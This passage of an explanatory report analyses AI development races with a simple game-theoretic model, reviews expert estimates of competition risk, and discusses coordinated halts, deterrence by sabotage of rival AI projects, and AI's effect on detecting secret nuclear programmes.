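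A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With n teams, each settles on a safety level of

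s = μ/(n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. Safety benefits a team only if it wins, and its chance of winning is 1 in n. As n grows, being careful is therefore worth less to each team, while the extra chance of winning from taking a little more risk stays the same.

If every team's capability is public, the leading team can divide its advantage over the second team by e and set its safety level at the result, again up to 1. Any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake it. The average advantage is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as more teams join.

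The table gives the chance of disaster at maximum enmity. A larger μ means differences in capability matter more to the outcome than cutting corners does.

| What teams know | μ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| Nothing | 4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 4 | 23% | 45% | 65% |

Unlike the counting formula, the race has only one chance of catastrophe, which comes from the winner. Adding teams raises the risk because it makes every team less careful, whereas Waltz expected new nuclear states to be cautious.

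The result depends on the conditions, though. If the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, μ is 1 and enmity is a tenth of its maximum, even ten teams choose full safety. When each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low, an extra team can reduce the risk, because the best of a larger group is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions and still win. Public information makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table, which weighs against calls for developers to be more open about their progress.

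Unlike these teams, real developers release many models instead of racing once, and some of their safety work also improves their products. They can also lose customers after an accident or face government rules. The model applies best if the first developer to reach some level of AI gains a lasting advantage and if caution slows development. In that case, a developer with a lead of a few months would have little time to be careful.

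*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, they gave a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers or states would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody took additional measures. With practical measures in place, the figure was between 5 and 10 per cent. The study counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a threshold far below what most people mean by a catastrophe in the nuclear debate. The experts also estimated the risk from competition as a whole, not how much one more developer would add.

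### Agreeing to stop

Barnett and Scher favour building the means for an internationally coordinated halt to advanced AI development, which they think might have to last for decades. A common argument is that a halt becomes harder to agree on as the number of developers grows, since a single developer that refuses can keep the race going. Grey and Segerie also warn that coordination failures can prevent action even when everybody agrees on the problem.

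If each developer has an independent 90 per cent chance of joining a halt, the chance that all of them join is 73 per cent for three developers and 35 per cent for ten. But their decisions would hardly be independent, because each might agree only if the others did, or a frightening accident might persuade all of them at once. A government can stop every company in its territory, so the number of governments that have to agree may matter more than the number of companies.

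A long halt also becomes harder to maintain if the cost of building a dangerous system keeps falling, because more people will be able to break the agreement each year. Barnett and Scher therefore give much attention to specialised chips, because whoever controls the supply can restrain developers without persuading each of them.

They argue that reducing the number of developers is not enough to make AI safe. They compare today's lightly regulated competition with a single American government project that races for global control. They rate the risk of misuse as high under competition and low under the national project, but the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. They also think the national project would raise the risk of war.

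Hendrycks and colleagues would instead use deterrence to restrain rival states. In their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the threat is to stop a project before it succeeds, which is closer to Israel's attacks on nuclear reactors than to retaliation after a nuclear strike.

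*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this scheme could become dangerously unstable. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and firing missiles at another great power's data centre could lead to nuclear war. Barnett and Scher add that the scheme is stable only if governments can see what their rivals are building. Governments would have to find and monitor each additional project.

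### AI and hidden nuclear programmes

AI may also change how many states acquire nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a contest between technologies that help a government hide a weapons programme and those that help inspectors find it. AI can assist both sides. It might guide less experienced engineers through design and manufacture, or help inspectors pick out suspicious sites in satellite images.

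The calculation covers about ten technically advanced states that could build a bomb but have not, each with an assumed 0.5 per cent chance a year of starting a secret programme, or about 5 per cent a year for the group. If AI progress soon levels off, the chance of at least one undetected programme over ten years is 16 per cent. If the technologies that help concealment double in power every seven months, the chance is 33 per cent, or 76 per cent if easier concealment also leads more governments to try. A large early investment in detection almost eliminates the risk if progress levels off, but only reduces the 76 per cent chance to about 59 per cent.

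Allison and Herzog offer the model for comparing policies, not for forecasting, and concede that real decisions to seek the bomb are "not truly independent events". The 1965 committee on proliferation, for example, expected an Indian bomb to lead to a Pakistani one. If programmes start in clusters like this, there would be more decades with no new programmes and more with several, even if the average per decade stayed the same.
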